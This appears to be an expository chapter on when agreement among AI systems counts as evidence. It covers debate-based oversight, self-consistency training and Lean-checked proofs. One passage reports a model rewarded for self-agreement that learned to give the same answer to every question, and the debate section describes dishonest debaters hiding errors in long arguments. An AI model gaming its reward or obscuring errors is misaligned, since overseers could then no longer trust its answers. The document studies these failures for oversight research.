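Climate scientists often run many models and look for predictions that the models share. In *When Climate Models Agree*, Parker (2011) concludes that agreement among the models of the time did not make an interesting hypothesis about future climate likely to be true, or even justify much more confidence in it. Her conclusion is only about agreement, not about the support that predictions get from physics and observations.

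The models' history helps explain her result. Knutti, Masson and Gettelman (2013), in *Climate model genealogy*, found that most models in the then-newest generation were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some also shared ideas and code with other models. The new generation did match observations better than the old one, which is a reason to trust it however many models agree.

Kuma and colleagues (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, explain that shared code makes climate models' results statistically dependent and can bias their averages. The problem grew in the next generation of models, partly because one model could contribute many runs. Several of these models also predicted much more warming from a given rise in carbon dioxide than assessments based on several kinds of evidence did, so some model averages differed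 from those assessments too. Counting how many models agreed would not have revealed this discrepancy, which became visible only when the models were compared with outside evidence.

The philosopher Corey Dethier sees the problem in agreement rather than in the models, and expects other ways of using the models to be more informative. Schupbach describes one such way in biology. The Volterra principle holds that a poison which kills both predators and prey tends to increase the number of prey. Every model of predators and prey makes simplifying assumptions, such as that prey can't hide. If a model without that assumption gives the same result, we can rule out the assumption as the cause, even though the two models may be almost identical.

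This works less directly for models than for experiments. Brown's minerals could have stayed still, but a model only shows what follows from its assumptions, and all the models may share a false assumption that nobody has thought to vary. *Robustness Reexamined* (Harris, 2025) examines the limits of Schupbach's account when the tests are models. Two language models are more like two climate models than like pollen and minerals, because separate teams built them from partly shared material and nobody designed them to check each other.

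### Which differences expose errors?

The easiest way to make the two systems differ is to use models from different companies, but in the probe experiments by Gorbett and colleagues, choosing a model from another family reduced false agreement only slightly. Using another company's model helps most in catching mistakes peculiar to one model, such as an arithmetic error or a preference for one answer option.

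New evidence can correct a mistake that both models learned. In *Long-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024) had a language model split long answers into single facts and check each one with Google searches. Its verdicts matched those of human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged the search-based check correct in 76. A search can still return the outdated leaflet, so the date and origin of what it finds matter as much as whether it agrees with the answer.

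Using a different method helps when the likely error is in the reasoning. Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Trust: Verify*, had a model translate mathematics problems and its own solutions into the formal language of Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. They then took a vote among only the solutions that Isabelle could verify. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, this beat an ordinary majority vote by more than 12%. The method needed no second model, because Isabelle would reject a faulty step however often the model repeated it.

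Running a program is a similar test for code. In *CodeT* (2022), Chen, Zhang and colleagues had a model write both candidate programs and tests for them, then ran the programs on the tests and favoured those that passed many tests and behaved like many other candidates. For OpenAI's code-davinci-002, an early coding model, this raised the success rate on the HumanEval benchmark from 47.0% to 65.8%. But the same model wrote the programs and the tests, so if it misread a request for the second largest number as a request for the largest, a wrong program could pass a wrong test. Running the code exposes programs that fail the tests, but someone still has to check that the tests are correct.

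### Rewarding each system for finding the other's errors

In most of the exchanges described so far, the systems had nothing to gain by disagreeing. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a contest instead. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge then decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's win is the other's loss, so training rewards each system for exposing the other's mistakes.

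Suppose B notices an error in A's answer. If B keeps quiet and the judge can't tell the two answers apart, B wins half the time. If B points out the error, B wins whenever the judge recognises it, which happens with probability q. B therefore has a better chance of winning by pointing out the error if q is above one half. This incentive depends on how well the judge assesses objections. If the judge easily believes false ones, B can also gain by making those.

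A rival system's failure to object can be better evidence than a friendly reviewer's approval. In an earlier example, a second model's approval doubled the odds that an answer was right. If a rival disputes 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, its failure to dispute an answer multiplies those odds by 90/20, or 4.5. But if both systems have learned the same false storage time of 28 days, the rival is no more likely to dispute it than if it were true, so its failure to object is not evidence. A rule that assigns the two systems opposite sides would force one of them to argue against 28 days, but it would have no good argument without information from the revised label.

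Irving and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple classifier that saw only six pixels of each image, while the debaters saw the whole image and chose which pixels to reveal. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% because the debaters had information it lacked.

Later experiments with language models fit that explanation. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models defended different answers to questions about a text that the judges couldn't read. Model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also found that debate helped on questions about a text hidden from the judge. When the judge had the same information as the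 debaters, as in mathematics and logic, debate was sometimes better and sometimes worse than letting the judge answer alone.

Having an opponent seems to matter as well as the training. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training models to win debates against copies of themselves made judges more accurate, while training a single model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not.

Sometimes neither side can find an error even when the evidence is in front of them. A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many steps that the honest one knows the argument is wrong but can't find where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes rules under which an honest debater can win without doing vastly more computation than its opponent. The proof requires the arguments to be stable, which roughly means that small errors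 in judging the steps don't overturn the conclusion.

### Rewarding agreement itself

Some training methods reward a model for agreeing with itself. In *TTRL* (test-time reinforcement learning, 2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues had a model answer each question many times. With no answer key, they treated the most common answer as correct and rewarded every response that matched it. This training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%. The trained model also did better than a majority vote of the original model's answers.

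Such training can help even when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 60, and a model's ten responses are three answers of 144, one of 60 and six different wrong answers. The method wrongly rewards the three answers of 144 and wrongly withholds a reward from 60. But it correctly withholds a reward from the other six, so six of the ten rewards are right. This protection disappears as the model gives the same wrong answer more often. If nine responses are 144 and one is 60, all ten rewards are wrong.

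In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, accuracy improved about as much as it did in training with an answer key, but it later collapsed, although the reward for agreement stayed high. The model had learned to give the same final answer to every question, which guarantees perfect agreement. Stopping early avoided the collapse. Taking the majority answers from a fixed earlier version of the model also made training more stable, because the model could no longer change the standard by which it was judged.

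Agreement loses its value as evidence even if accuracy never collapses. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. It is right 70% of the time on 80 of them and 40% of the time on the other 20. Training then makes it always give the answer it originally gave more often.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one answer | 64% | 80% |
| Two separate answers agree | 57% | 100% |
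| Agreed answers that are right | 75% | 80% |

The model is better after training, and its matching answers are right slightly more often. But a second matching answer no longer makes the first more likely to be right, whereas before training it raised the chance from 64% to 75%. Developers who reward agreement need some other way to find the remaining errors.

### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

In November 2026, two companies' AI systems agreed on the answer to a question open since 1979. Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another about four hours later. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* column reported in December that both companies had supplied versions verified by Lean, a program for checking proofs.

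The conjecture concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, both add up the products formed by taking one number from each row and column, but the determinant gives some products a minus sign. Because of those signs, the determinant needs only a number of additions and multiplications that grows polynomially with the table's size n, such as n² or n³, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains. VP is the class of polynomials that are easy in this sense. The permanent belongs to the larger class VNP, and the two companies' models proved that it isn't in VP.

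The two results are not identical. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the number of operations that each proof shows to be necessary:

Anthropic: at least 2^(c (log n)^(4/3))

OpenAI: at least 2^(c (log n)^(5/4))

Here c is some positive constant, which can differ between the proofs. Any power nᵏ equals 2^(k log n), with logarithms to base 2, so both bounds eventually exceed every power of n. If c were 1 in both, Anthropic's bound would pass n² when n exceeds 256, and OpenAI's when n exceeds 65,536. Anthropic's bound is stronger and implies OpenAI's, so for anyone who accepts Anthropic's theorem, OpenAI's proof can add only another reason to believe OpenAI's bound or a better understanding of why it is true.

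Before anyone had checked either proof, a second one would have been strong evidence that the result was correct. Long proofs often contain gaps, and two proofs that take different routes are unlikely to fail at the same point. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, an article in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, that these two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. But the proof checker Lean verifies that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. Faisal (2026) reports in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* that Anthropic's paper is 70 pages long and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines. Once Lean has accepted all of those lines, hardly any risk of a gap remains, so a second proof can reduce that risk only slightly.

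| What could still be wrong | Does Lean's approval of one proof rule it out? | Does a second Lean proof help? |
|---|---|---|
| A gap in the reasoning | Yes | Hardly, as little risk is left |
| A formal statement that differs from the conjecture | No | Yes, if its writers stated the conjecture separately and didn't make the same slip |
| A wrong definition in a library that both proofs use | No | No |
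| A fault in Lean | No | Only if the second proof doesn't depend on the same fault |

Lean sometimes has faults. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use the program, links to a post-mortem on one from August 2026. Checking the proof with a separately written checker would address that risk more directly than a second proof in Lean. The second proof is worth more to mathematicians for its mathematics, since a different way of proving a theorem can supply tools for other problems.

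### What a proof checker leaves to people

A proof checker can't check whether a formal statement matches what its writers meant. Xena gives the example of an attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. The Lean version makes the same claim about all natural numbers, but in Lean these include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed, although it is false.

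Nobody could prove that version, so a proof gives some protection against mistakes in the statement, since many of them make the theorem false. The dangerous mistakes leave the statement true but weaker. In the case of VP ≠ VNP, a calculation may reuse its intermediate results any number of times. If the formal definition accidentally forbade this, calculations would generally need more operations, and the theorem would be easier to prove. Lean would accept a correct proof of that weaker theorem. A person who knows the subject therefore has to read the definitions of the permanent, of a calculation and of its size, but not the whole proof.

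The amount of reading needed to check what a formal theorem says varies enormously. Xena describes the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem about the building blocks of symmetry. A reader would have to check the definitions in about 5,600 lines of code just to know what the theorem says. According to Xena, the best evidence that these definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem.

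The formal statement may also be a different theorem. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers. A few days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) noted in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By November, Xena had counted about 38 papers, out of 290 with Lean code, in which the code didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had never said that the code did. The code for a paper on Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, proved one of the paper's corollaries instead. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the paper's title could easily have thought the check covered the conjecture.

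The check was still valuable. OpenAI withdrew three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. In Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, a collection of mathematics that AI has translated into Lean, too, Lean checks the proofs and people have to verify that the formal statements are faithful to the originals.

Two separately written statements can make this easier. A reader can compare the definitions line by line and ask for a Lean proof that one statement implies the other. If the proof attempt fails, at least one statement may need correcting. Even with a proof, the two statements could share a misunderstanding that only someone who knows what Valiant conjectured would notice.

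### A procedure for using two systems

These findings support a fairly simple procedure for anyone who wants to check one AI system with another.

1. Ask both systems separately and save their answers before either reads the other's. Give them the same question and don't suggest an answer. In the medical study by Nguyen and colleagues, the opening votes were a better guide to mistakes than the votes after consultation.

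2. If the answers differ, let the systems exchange reasons for one round, or two at most. Choi and colleagues found that accuracy fell when debate went on for longer. Ask each system for its sources and for the exact step it disputes. Don't ask them to reach agreement or describe one as more reliable, since such wording can change the outcome without adding evidence.

3. Record every change of answer and the reason for it. A revised label or a specific arithmetic mistake is a reason that someone can check. If a system changes its answer only because the other's reply was convincing, count the new agreement as one opinion.

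4. Choose an outside check that would fail if the likeliest error had occurred. For a program, run tests based on the original requirements. For a calculation, use software that computes it, and for a factual claim, find the current primary source. The result shouldn't count as just one more vote, because a wrong majority could outvote it.

5. Give unresolved disputes to a person who has the opening answers, the changes and the results of the check. That person also needs permission to leave the question open, because a rule that demands a consensus can produce one without any new evidence.

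The outside check matters even when the opening answers match, since the other steps can't reveal a shared error. A user who can't check every answer can check the most consequential ones and a random sample of the rest. If 10% of agreed answers were wrong, 30 chosen at random would all pass a reliable check only about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so if all 30 do pass, the true error rate is probably below 10%. That result applies only to questions like those in the sample, so a user who moves from storage times to drug interactions needs a new sample.

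Checking the vial takes so little effort that sampling makes no sense. The user can read the storage instructions on the current label and ask a pharmacist if they are unclear or the vial has been kept in unusual conditions.
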